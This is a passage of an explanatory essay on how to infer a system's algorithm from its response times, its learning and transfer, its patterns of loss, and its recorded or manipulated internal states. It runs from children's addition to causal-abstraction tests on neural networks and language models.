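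In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman reported that the min model fitted first-graders' times well. Each extra count added about 410 milliseconds, so 5 + 4 should take about 820 milliseconds longer than 7 + 2, although the sums are equal. The exceptions were doubles such as 3 + 3, which the children solved quickly whatever their size. Groen and Parkman suggested that the children remembered these answers.

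Adults' times also increased with the smaller number, but only by about 20 milliseconds per unit, which is too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman proposed that adults usually remember the answer and count only when memory fails. If they count on 5% of problems, at the children's speed of 410 milliseconds per unit, the average increase is 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds per unit. In this explanation, the 20 milliseconds is an average of the slopes for counting (410) and remembering (0), not the time anyone takes per count.

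Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that averaging had also misled researchers about children. He recorded solution times and asked the children how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, they increased linearly with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. But the children reported five strategies, and said they had counted from the larger number on only 36% of trials. On the rest, they said they had guessed, remembered the answer, counted from 1, or split the problem into easier ones.

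Children's reports of their own thinking could be wrong, so Siegler checked them against their solution times. The min model accounted for 86% of the variance on trials where children reported counting from the larger number, but less than 40% for each of the other strategies. This difference would be hard to explain if the reports were unrelated to what the children did. Siegler concluded that "the min model is wrong" as an account of how children add in general, though it describes one of their strategies well.

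Separating the strategies doesn't settle every dispute. When adults add numbers no larger than 4, their response times increase almost linearly with the sum. Some psychologists attribute this to fast, unconscious counting. Others reply that the data clearly depart from the counting model, and that a model of memory in which similar problems interfere with one another predicts the same times very accurately.

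### Anderson's argument that any timing can be imitated

Psychologists were debating whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the line is vertical". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour, including response times, could never show which view was right.

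A representation predicts nothing on its own, he pointed out, because we also need to know what processes use it. His general model has three:

- E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation;
- T changes one internal representation into another;
- D decodes a representation into a response.

Suppose a one-to-one function f translates each representation in this model into one in a rival model, and a computable function f⁻¹ translates it back. The rival can then encode a stimulus by applying E and then f. Whenever the original applies T, the rival applies f⁻¹, T and then f. To respond, it applies f⁻¹ and then D. The rival gives the same responses as the original after the same number of steps.

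We can try this on an adder that counts on from 57 to 125 in decimal. The rival stores the current number as its remainders modulo 8 and modulo 25, so 57 becomes (1, 7). It could take a step by translating (1, 7) back to 57, adding 1 and translating 58 into (2, 8), or it could add 1 to each remainder directly. After 68 steps it reaches (5, 0), which it translates into 125. If its steps take as long as the original's, we can't tell the two apart by timing them on any of the 10,000 questions.

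Anderson's own example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people decided whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind rotates a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. In Anderson's propositional model, a list describes the letter's lines and their angles, and the mind changes the angles in equally small steps. He considered changing a number slowly no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly.

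The times match only if each step of the rival takes as long as the corresponding step of the original. In the worst case, the rival has to carry out f⁻¹, T and f in the time the original takes for T alone, so Anderson allowed it to run faster. Knowledge of the brain might rule out such a speed-up, but he thought psychologists didn't have that knowledge. He accepted that physiological data could settle the question, and that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the options.

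### The replies, and strong equivalence

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem didn't support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that image models appear to have such differences.

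The four adders show why the assumption matters. Column addition and counting on have no such function between them, because they are only weakly equivalent. Anderson's construction turns counting on into counting in another notation, not into column addition. The original adder and its rival are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, because their intermediate states match. Anderson had some sympathy with people who felt the distinction between two such models was almost meaningless.

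Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that a theory must specify both a representation and the processes that use it, but he was more optimistic about testing such theories. He wanted them to be strongly equivalent to the mind in a stricter sense than Buller's. For Pylyshyn, two systems are strongly equivalent if they carry out the same algorithm using the same basic operations. He called the set of these operations the functional architecture. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* compares it to the operations built into an information processor, from which programmers construct everything else.

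The architecture limits how freely a modeller can adjust the times of operations to fit the data. If "add 1" is a basic operation that takes 400 milliseconds, it should take about that long in every task that uses it. A modeller who speeds it up to explain one experiment has to use the faster time in all the others. The decimal counter and the remainder counter could then differ in running time, because one changes a single number at each step and the other changes two. To use this difference, though, the investigator needs independent evidence of which operations are basic.

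In Buller's view, neither response times nor people's reports of their thinking can help choose between computational models unless the states in those models correspond to particular kinds of brain state. If a step such as "carry 1" could be a different physical event each time it occurred, there would be little reason to expect it always to take the same amount of time.

A cruder form of mimicry needs no translation function. A table can contain a waiting time beside each sum, so that the device finds 125 immediately but displays it only after the time that 68 counts would have taken. This table exactly reproduces the timings of counting on. The investigator can dismiss this possibility if she has reason to believe that nobody added deliberate delays, and she usually does. Delays can make a fast device look slow, but a device that needs 68 counts can't answer in the time of one lookup unless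 its counts are that much faster. An unexpectedly quick answer is therefore stronger evidence than a slow one.

### One step after another, or several at once

In addition by remainders, neither remainder depends on the other, so a device can compute them one after the other (serially) or at the same time (in parallel). Running times don't always distinguish the two, though we might expect them to increase with the number of tasks in a serial system and stay flat in a parallel one. In 1966, Saul Sternberg found that the time people took to search a short list in memory increased linearly with its length, and concluded that they checked one item at a time.

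Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why a linear increase in response time with the number of items doesn't show that a system processes them one at a time. Suppose each item needs one unit of work and the system can do ten units per second. A serial system finishes four items in 0.4 seconds, and so does a parallel system that divides its capacity equally among them. In both systems, the time increases with the number of items because capacity is limited. Townsend and others proved such equivalences for wide classes of models, including ones in which processing times vary randomly.

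Running times that stay flat as the number of items grows are more informative. Under certain conditions they are strong evidence for parallel processing, because a serial system would normally take longer to process more items.

Townsend also describes tests that can separate the two kinds of system when times increase. One method looks for two changes to the task, each of which slows only one process. Suppose processes A and B each take 300 milliseconds, and each change adds 100 milliseconds to one of them. The total times in milliseconds would be:

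| System | Neither slowed | Only A slowed | Only B slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 600 | 700 | 700 | 800 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 300 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Parallel, waits for the first | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 |

In the serial system, the two delays add up. In a parallel system that must wait for both processes, slowing A makes no difference once B is equally slow. In a parallel system that responds as soon as either process finishes, the response is delayed only if both are slowed. Random variation makes these differences less sharp, but the pattern remains if the processes run independently.

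These conclusions assume that each change affects only one process. Townsend accepts that every method needs assumptions and recommends using several methods. *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) shows how much can depend on these assumptions. It examines two popular families of models in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. If a modeller may assume any pattern of random variation from trial to trial, either family can fit any set of choices and response times.

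### Timing a language model

Running time reveals much less about a standard transformer, which does nearly the same number of multiplications to produce one token whatever numbers are in the question. If "57 + 3 =" and "57 + 68 =" have the same number of tokens and each answer is a single token, the delay should be about the same for both. The weights could implement a lookup table, column-by-column addition or arithmetic with remainders without changing that delay.

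The fixed amount of work does rule out some procedures. If each count needs at least one layer, a network with 40 layers can't make 68 counts in sequence before it gives a one-token answer. It could still combine many counts into one operation, but that would be a different procedure from counting by ones.

Total response time depends mainly on the number of tokens. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found the two almost proportional, with a further slowdown for long contexts. Companies train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and switching on reasoning made some models in that study more than ten times slower. In reasoning models, the amount of computation can vary with the question, and researchers can measure it by counting tokens.

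For *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. They recorded people's response times and the number of tokens in each model's reasoning. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they didn't time the models because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. The published study covered seven types of problem. Within each type, problems that took people longer tended to require more tokens. The same was true between types, and arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models.

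Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found a similar correlation for three frontier models judging which online content to moderate. Question length may explain such correlations, since longer questions take people longer to read and also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems about finding the best explanation. Question length correlated strongly with human response times (r = 0.669), so the analysis removed its effect from both measures. The relationship remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

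It is less clear that token count measures the work a problem needs. Users can set some models to low, medium or high effort, which changes how much they write. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting made no difference to how well reasoning length matched human times, though it tested only two models from the GPT-OSS family. It also calls token count a coarse measure, since some tokens may need more of the network's layers than others. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result. If token count measured the necessary steps, the task with the extra addition should have taken more tokens.

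De Varda and colleagues replied to one critic that a model's written reasoning can account for how much effort human thinking takes, even if it doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer. They may be right, but this wouldn't show which algorithm the model uses, because the same problems can be hard for two systems for different reasons. For example, adding longer numbers takes more time both for a person who adds in columns and for a model that writes out its counts.

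A better test would use questions for which the methods would produce reasoning of different lengths. Column-by-column reasoning should be about as long for 57 + 41 as for 57 + 11, since neither sum has a carry. Reasoning that counts on by ones should contain 30 more counts for 57 + 41.

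## Evidence from learning, forgetting and damage

Besides timing an adder, the investigator can change it, by teaching it something new or damaging part of it, and see which abilities change together. Suppose she trains the unknown adder to give only the last digit of each sum. Column addition produces that digit in its first step, whereas the remainder method has to recover the whole sum first. If she asks instead for the sum's remainder on division by 8, the remainder adder already computes it, but the column adder has to learn to divide. A stored table has no advantage on either task, because training has to replace its entries one at a time. An adder that learns last digits quickly and remainders slowly therefore probably works in columns, provided that it builds new skills from steps it already has.

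### Two grammars for the same sentences

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the problem for language in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books. The two grammars generate the same infinite set of sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Quine said that both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. In his sense, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it.

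Native speakers can't state most of the rules of their language. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that they nevertheless follow one particular system unconsciously, so one of two extensionally equivalent grammars could be right and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could decide between them. One grammar might divide "Smith likes Jones" into "Smith" and "likes Jones", and another into "Smith likes" and "Jones". Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help if linguists can't explain what the question means. Quine said the two hypotheses must predict different behaviour from speakers in some observable situation, beyond judgments of which sentences are well formed. He suggested looking at which transformations of a sentence, or inferences from it, speakers accept.

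Chomsky replied to Quine that in every science, more than one theory fits the evidence, and that linguists have more evidence than a list of acceptable sentences. For example, "Flying planes can be dangerous" has two meanings, which a grammar can explain by giving the sentence two structures. A grammar should also fit psychologists' findings on how children acquire language, how people process it and how brain damage impairs it. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, and argues against it. Chomsky identified the right kinds of evidence, but to use them, a linguist has to know what pattern of learning or loss each grammar predicts.

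### Evans's hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans worked out such predictions for a tiny language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John and "F" for being bald, "Fa" means that John is bald. One speaker could know the sentences through 100 separate rules, one per sentence. Another could have a rule for each of the 20 words and a general principle for combining them. Both speakers would understand every sentence correctly.

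The two speakers should differ when they learn a new name, k. If someone explains "Fk" to the speaker with word rules, he can work out the other nine sentences about k. The speaker with sentence rules learns only that sentence and still has to learn the other nine. Forgetting should also affect them differently. A speaker who forgets his rule for "a" loses all ten sentences about John, while one who forgets a sentence rule loses only that sentence.

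Evans therefore treated tacit (unconscious) knowledge of a theory of meaning as a set of dispositions, one for each word that has its own rule. As Wright (1986) explains, the correct form of the theory then depends on the causal structure of the states, presumably in the brain, that underlie those dispositions.

The adders differ in the same way. A column adder that loses the sum 7 + 8 fails whenever a 7 and an 8 share a column, which happens in 396 of the 10,000 questions, while a stored table that loses an entry fails on one question.

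Some brain damage gives no evidence about the rules a speaker uses. Chomsky imagined a person whose brain injury spares the language centres but prevents any use of language. After such an injury, both of Evans's speakers would be unable to use any of the 100 sentences. If they recovered without relearning anything, the rules must have survived.

### Davies's memory grid

Losses can also come in groups for reasons unrelated to rules. The philosopher Martin Davies showed this in 1987 with an example recounted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A speaker has 100 separate sentence rules and stores them in a 10 × 10 grid of memory cells, which depend on two kinds of nutrient. We can picture one flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other down the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences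 about John, just as if he had lost a rule for the name "a", though he never had such a rule. The supply lines group the cells regardless of the information in them.

Davies proposed looking at revision as well as loss. Suppose both speakers discover that "a" refers to Jack, not John. The speaker with a rule for "a" can make one correction that changes how they interpret all ten sentences containing it, while the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells, however nutrients are distributed among them.

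Revision can also distinguish between two sets of word rules. In one, "F" stands for baldness, and a general principle explains how names and predicates combine. In the other, each predicate has its own instructions for combining with a name. If the language changed so that every sentence described the past, the speaker with the general principle would need one correction, while the other speaker would need ten, one for each predicate.

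*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a version of the nutrient story couldn't also explain revision. Perhaps one could, but it would need a more sophisticated mechanism. A mechanism that copied one corrected cell along John's row would make all ten sentences mean that Jack is bald. To revise them correctly, it would have to replace John with Jack and keep each predicate unchanged, and a speaker with that mechanism comes close to having a reusable rule for "a". Patterns of revision are therefore harder to imitate by accident than patterns of loss.

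Wright also objected that such patterns might show sensitivity only to the form of the words, not their meaning. This objection matters a good deal for whether speakers have tacit knowledge of meanings, but less for an investigator who only wants to know whether a system uses 100 rules or 20.

### A hundred networks trained on 2x + 2

Researchers can run tests like Davies's many times from the same starting point by copying a neural network and teaching each copy something different. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, did this with 100 small networks that had learned to return 2x + 2 for inputs from −50 to 50. A network could compute this function by doubling x and then adding 2, which they write as 2·x + 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling, which they write as 2·(x + 1). They acknowledged that there are other ways,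 and asked which of these two was closer to each network's algorithm.

Each network had one input, three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 ReLU neurons, and one output. The networks started with different random weights. Whenever one failed to learn the task, the researchers gave it new random weights and trained it again, so all 100 ended up computing nearly the same function.

The test relies on transfer learning, the effect of earlier learning on how fast a system learns something new. Psychologists have long used this effect to find out what an animal has already learned. In 1948, for example, Edward Tolman concluded that rodents that had wandered around a maze had learned a map of it, because they were then quicker to learn routes through it. Morrison and colleagues reasoned that a network should be quicker to learn a function that requires fewer changes to its algorithm:

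| New function | Changes to 2·x + 2 | Changes to 2·(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | One, giving 4·x + 2 | Two, giving 4·(x + 0.5) |
| 4x + 4 | Two, giving 4·x + 4 | One, giving 4·(x + 1) |

They trained copies of each network on six such pairs of functions, in which the multiplier of x was 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 or 20. One function in each pair added 2, and the other added its multiplier. For a multiplier of 20, the functions were 20x + 2 and 20x + 20.

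Training adjusts a network's weights after each batch, a small group of examples. Morrison and colleagues counted a network as faster at one function in a pair if its error on that function was lower after more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data, ignoring batches after both errors had settled. They attributed 2·x + 2 to a network that was faster at the functions ending in "+ 2" in at least five of the six pairs, and 2·(x + 1) to one that was faster at the other functions in at least five.

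By this rule, 13 networks used something like 2·x + 2 and 54 something like 2·(x + 1). The other 33 received no algorithm.

To see whether chance could explain this, suppose each pair were a coin flip. Six flips have 64 equally likely results, and 14 of these have at least five heads or at least five tails. Each network would then have about a 21.9% chance of being assigned an algorithm, so we would expect about 22 of the 100 networks to be assigned one. The probability of 67 or more is below 10⁻¹³.

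This calculation treats the six flips as independent. But the six tests start from the same weights and use very similar tasks, so one lasting feature of those weights could push all six results in the same direction. The result shows convincingly that the networks differ consistently, but they may still use the same algorithm.

Morrison and colleagues also added two pairs, with multipliers of 32 and 64, and repeated the classification with all 28 possible sets of six pairs from the eight. The average agreement was about 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Some of that agreement comes from overlap, because any two sets share at least four pairs.

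### Other methods did not find the same division

The networks' outputs didn't reveal which group each network belonged to. Morrison and colleagues measured performance on the original inputs, on inputs from 50 to 150 and on inputs from 500 to 600, and found no significant relation to the transfer result. A classifier trained on these measurements did best by answering 2·(x + 1) every time, which was right for 54% of the networks. We would expect this if the networks' outputs differed only by small approximation errors, since the two procedures give the same output for every number.

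The researchers then examined the networks' hidden layers using linear decoding, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer, but this favours neither procedure because each quantity is easy to compute from the input or the output. Activation patterns were no more alike within a group than between groups.

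Weights were only slightly more alike within a group than between groups, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match as well as possible. They also trained a decoder on 80 networks to predict a network's group from its 101 weights and biases, then tested it on 20 others. Across 100 different splits, its best accuracy was 65% and its next best was 55%. A more complex decoder did no better than 65%.

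Two experiments with images had similar results. In one, networks labelled pictures of squares, circles, ellipses and capsules. The researchers divided the shapes into two pairs and gave one pair a value of 1 and the other a value of −1. They multiplied the shape's value by the sum of the object's shade, the background's shade and the object's area, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The correct label was 1 if the result was positive and 0 otherwise. A network could detect each pair of shapes jointly or each shape separately. A network with joint detectors never needed to tell apart the two shapes in a pair, so it should be slow to learn labels that pair the shapes differently, and faster to learn labels that keep the pairs but reverse the effect of shade or area. By this test, 29 of the 60 networks had joint detectors and 24 had separate detectors.

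The other experiment used coloured three-dimensional shapes and a rule that multiplied some of the features together. Twenty networks received joint detectors and 36 received separate ones. In both experiments, the standard comparisons of outputs, activations and weights failed to recover the groups.

### Learning speed can depend on the scale of the weights

The networks may differ in something other than their algorithms. One possibility is the relative size of the weights in different layers, which can change without affecting the outputs at all. A network with a single hidden neuron and no ReLU shows how this could happen. It computes v(ux + c), and we can give it two different sets of weights:

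- Network A multiplies x by 1, adds 1 and multiplies the result by 2.
- Network B multiplies x by 10, adds 10 and multiplies the result by 0.2.

Networks A and B both return 2x + 2. The hidden neuron's value is x + 1 in A and 10·(x + 1) in B, so they are the same network in different units. The natural description of both is 2·(x + 1).

Now we train copies of both on 4x + 2 and on 4x + 4 by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. For inputs from −50 to 50, a wrong slope causes much larger errors than a wrong constant, so the slope uv rises from 2 to 4 before training has directly corrected the constant much. If the training steps are very small, v² − u² hardly changes during this time.

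In A, v² − u² starts at 4 − 1 = 3, so when uv reaches 4, u is about 1.67 and v about 2.40. Since c is still close to 1, the constant vc has risen only from 2 to 2.4, which is much closer to the 2 in 4x + 2 than to the 4 in 4x + 4. In B, u barely moves and v doubles to 0.4, so the constant also doubles, from 2 to 4, the value in 4x + 4.

The constant takes much longer to correct than the slope, so most of the training happens after this point. A then learns faster on 4x + 2 and B on 4x + 4, and the same calculation gives the same pattern for the other five pairs. The transfer test would therefore suggest that A computes 2·x + 2 and B computes 2·(x + 1), which is wrong about A because A adds 1 before it doubles.

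The networks in the experiment were larger and contained ReLU neurons, so this calculation doesn't show that the scale of the weights caused the division there. But Morrison and colleagues' checks don't rule it out. They compared weights by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size, and 80 networks are few for training a decoder with 101 inputs.

### Learning speed can depend on the training method

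Morrison and colleagues themselves give an example of training influencing the transfer test's result. They built a small network by hand whose parts plainly carry out 2·x + 2, then trained it on new functions. With ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. When they added a penalty for differences between the network's weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster. The transfer test therefore points to 2·x + 2 under the first learning rule and 2·(x + 1) under the second, although the network starts with the same weights both times. A search for parts finds 2·x + 2 in both cases.

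Testing also changes the system. Researchers can avoid this problem with a network by testing separate copies, but they can't do that with a person. Practising 4x + 2 affects how someone then learns 4x + 4, so psychologists would have to teach the tasks in different orders to different people and compare averages. Those averages could hide a mixture of algorithms, as averaged solution times did in the studies of children's addition that Siegler criticised.

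### Could transfer define the algorithm?

The disagreement over the handcrafted network leaves two options. The first is that a network's parts determine which algorithm it has. In that case, the transfer test was wrong about this network, and current evidence gives no reason to trust the test on the other 100. Morrison and colleagues point out that researchers might still find parts that match the groups, perhaps by using the groups to guide the search. The second option is that transfer determines which algorithm a network has, in which case a network can have an algorithm without having parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps.

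Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, defends this alternative as the "learning aptitude definition". On this definition, how quickly a network learns other input-output mappings determines which algorithm it implements. Suppose a network has learned the outputs of 2x + 2 for only the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it has memorised them, it needs four adjustments to learn either 4x + 2 or 4x + 4, so it should learn both equally fast. Morrison compares an algorithm's parameters to knobs that must turn as the network learns. The knobs are hard to find because they emerge from the whole process that adjusts the weights, but he still considers them real.

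The definition is appealing because it lets researchers attribute algorithms to many more networks than the few for which they have found matching parts. Its claims are also testable, because a network's speed on some new tasks should predict its speed on others.

This definition makes a network's algorithm depend on its learning rule and training data, which Morrison thinks is less objectionable than it first appears. But the investigator wanted to know how a device gets from 57 and 68 to 125. If an engineer replaced its learning rule, the device could still add 57 and 68 by exactly the same steps and yet, by this definition, use a different algorithm. That seems to me a reason to treat the definition as one of learning potential and to keep "algorithm" for what happens during the calculation.

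Defining a system's algorithm by transfer also implies that systems that cannot learn, such as pocket calculators, have no algorithm. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer test can't be used on such systems, and mention a fixed network for early vision as a possible case. If transfer is only evidence of an algorithm, such a network still has one, but researchers must find it in another way.

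## Evidence from intermediate states

An investigator who can open the adder has two new options. She can record its intermediate states while it works on a sum, and she can change one of those states and see what happens to the answer. (She can also study the hardware while it is idle, as Shirriff did with the Pentium's transistors, but a trained network's weights rarely mean much on sight.)

### What a recording shows

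Suppose she records every memory cell during all 10,000 sums. One cell, K, contains 1 in the 4,500 sums whose units digits add up to ten or more, and 0 in the other 5,500. She can conclude that the device works out the carry, which she could not have learned from any list of correct answers. Neither counting on nor addition by remainders requires this step.

She doesn't know yet whether the device uses the carry to get its answers. The device might add by remainders and use K only to operate an indicator lamp. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example for a language model in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. Anyone recording the neuron can read off the gender, but the model gives the same outputs with or without the neuron.

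Inferring a variable from internal states in this way is called decoding, and Morrison and colleagues tried it on their 2x + 2 networks. Researchers usually decode by training a second, smaller program, called a probe. A powerful probe can find a variable that the system never computes. For example, a counting adder stores 57 and 68 before it starts, so a probe that adds the last digits of the stored numbers can report a carry. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks' activations, and they urge researchers to think carefully about what the presence of that information shows.

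### Swapping in a carry from another sum

To find out whether the adder uses K, the investigator can set K to 0 while the adder computes 57 + 68. If K only operates a lamp, the answer is still 125. If the adder works in columns and K holds the carry to the tens, the answer is 115. An accidental lost carry would give the same answer, but here the investigator knows where the error happened because she caused it.

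She has to choose the new value with some care. Writing 7 into K could put the device into a state that it never reaches in normal use, and its response might reveal little about how it normally adds. She can avoid such values by copying K from another sum. This is an interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The device works on one sum, the base, but with part of its internal state taken from its work on another, the source. If K holds the carry, the results should be:

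| Base | Source | Carry copied from source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 + 68 | 52 + 34 | 0 | 115 |
| 52 + 34 | 57 + 68 | 1 | 96 |
| 57 + 68 | 29 + 13 | 1 | 125 |

The last row is useful even though the answer doesn't change. If the cell held the whole sum of the units digits, and the device took both the carry and the final digit from it, copying the cell from 29 + 13 would replace 15 with 12 and give 122. An answer of 125 therefore supports the hypothesis that the cell holds only the carry.

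The same test works on other algorithms. In a remainder adder, the investigator could copy the sum's remainder modulo 8 from 52 + 34, which is 6, into the computation of 57 + 68. The recovery formula would then give 150 instead of 125, and changing a single carry could not produce that answer.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general definition of what these tests check for. It treats an algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Column addition, for example, has variables for the digits, the carries and the answer. An alignment links the model to a network by assigning each variable a separate, non-overlapping group of the network's parts and a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. Some parts may belong to no group. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also requires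 that every value of a variable correspond to some activations.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it doesn't matter whether we intervene first or translate first. Changing the network's activations and then translating the result must give the same values as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. For the carry c, stored in a group of parts G, the interchange tests check whether

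network(b, with G copied from s) = algorithm(b, with c copied from s)

for every base b and source s. There are 100 million such pairs for the 10,000 sums, so researchers usually test a sample and report the share of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy. The thinking behind this, according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), is that a system has a particular causal structure if certain counterfactual statements about interventions are true of it.

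Buller's strong equivalence requires a one-to-one match between states. Causal abstraction allows many network states to correspond to one value of the carry, but it also requires the match to hold under interventions, which strong equivalence does not.

A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds u + c and another holds u − c, where c is the carry and u is some other quantity. Neither value equals c, but half their difference does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore extends interchange interventions to such variables. Researchers apply a reversible map to the activations, swap one of the resulting coordinates, and then reverse the map. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make these interventions succeed.

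### How much evidence a claim needs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, use a quantity they call information distance to address how many experiments, such as recordings and interventions, it takes to establish a claim. They describe a mechanism, θ, by the probabilities with which each state of the system leads to the next. An experimenter has a list of actions, each of which prepares the system, lets it run and records chosen parts. She wants to establish a claim, such as "this device passes a carry", while keeping the probability of asserting it wrongly to at most α.

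Of all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, the most troublesome is the one that her experiments can hardly tell apart from θ. The information distance measures how much evidence an average trial provides against it:

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a))

P(θ, a) gives the probability of each result of action a under mechanism θ, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim. The minimum is strictly an infimum, since there may be no nearest such mechanism. The KL term is the average log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ′ when θ is true. The experimenter chooses the weights w, which are the shares of trials given to each action, to maximize the distance.

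If D* is positive, she can establish the claim, but any procedure that is sure to succeed needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For example, suppose a sensor misreads cell K one time in ten, and the nearest falsifying mechanism is a device whose cell K always contains 0. On 57 + 68, the sensor reads 1 with probability 0.9 if the device is a column adder and 0.1 if it is the rival. The KL term is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs at least 1.7 trials on average.

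Suppose she may only enter sums and read answers, and one of the rivals is an extensionally equivalent device without a carry. Both devices give each answer with the same probability, so every likelihood ratio is 1, every KL term for that rival is 0, and D* is 0. He and colleagues prove that a procedure with a 5% limit on false assertions can then assert the claim at most 5% of the time even when it is true, however many trials she runs.

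One exact example uses two small systems of noisy on-off units. In the first, each of four units takes input from the other three and switches on, with occasional errors, when an odd number of them are on. In the second, the units form a chain and each copies the one before. If an experimenter sets the input unit and reads the output unit two steps later, both systems give the same results with the same probabilities. They still differ internally, for example in integrated information, a measure that one theory identifies with consciousness, which is 0.28 bits for the first system and 0 for the chain. An experimenter who also records one interior unit one step after the input, using a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, reaches odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

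Recording some of a system's units isn't always enough to determine how the others work. In a similar five-unit network, two units were hidden from the sensors, and each had a fidelity that measured how reliably it worked. Recordings of the other three units, however long, depended only on the product of the two fidelities. They couldn't distinguish fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 from 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. Setting one hidden unit once was enough to distinguish such cases.

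### Thirty networks and 223 claims

He and colleagues also applied their theory to circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers say carry out particular computations. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were right every time.

In the interchange test, a network reads three digits, such as 101, which has an even number of 1s. In a separate run, it reads another three, such as 100, which has an odd number. The researchers copy the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, and the network then reads three more digits. The swap succeeds if the final answer is correct for the second run's digits followed by the last three. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of digits, few enough to compute the exact success rate for every set of units.

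The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference was not visible in the outputs. The networks may still share one algorithm, in which each keeps a running record of odd or even, and differ only in how many units they spread it over, which in Marr's terms is a difference in implementation. The count also depends on the 90% threshold. During the training of one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three when a three-unit set crossed the threshold.

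The researchers then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The components were attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. The tasks were naming a country's capital, answering multiple-choice questions, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". For each model and task, the researchers searched for small sets of heads that seemed to carry the answer. Before the main test, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take.

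The researchers established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the range they had predicted. Most of the variation comes from how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold, since halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes far more interventions, because it requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000. Where the researchers established both kinds of claim, they knew the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

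A less careful method measures each set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accepts the claim if any rate is above the threshold. In tests on six versions of GPT-2, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

These results give claims about internal mechanisms the same kind of error rate as other statistical claims. The claims they support are modest, though. For example, "at most two heads are enough" could be true of several different pairs of heads, and it doesn't specify what the heads compute.

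### Many explanations of one small network

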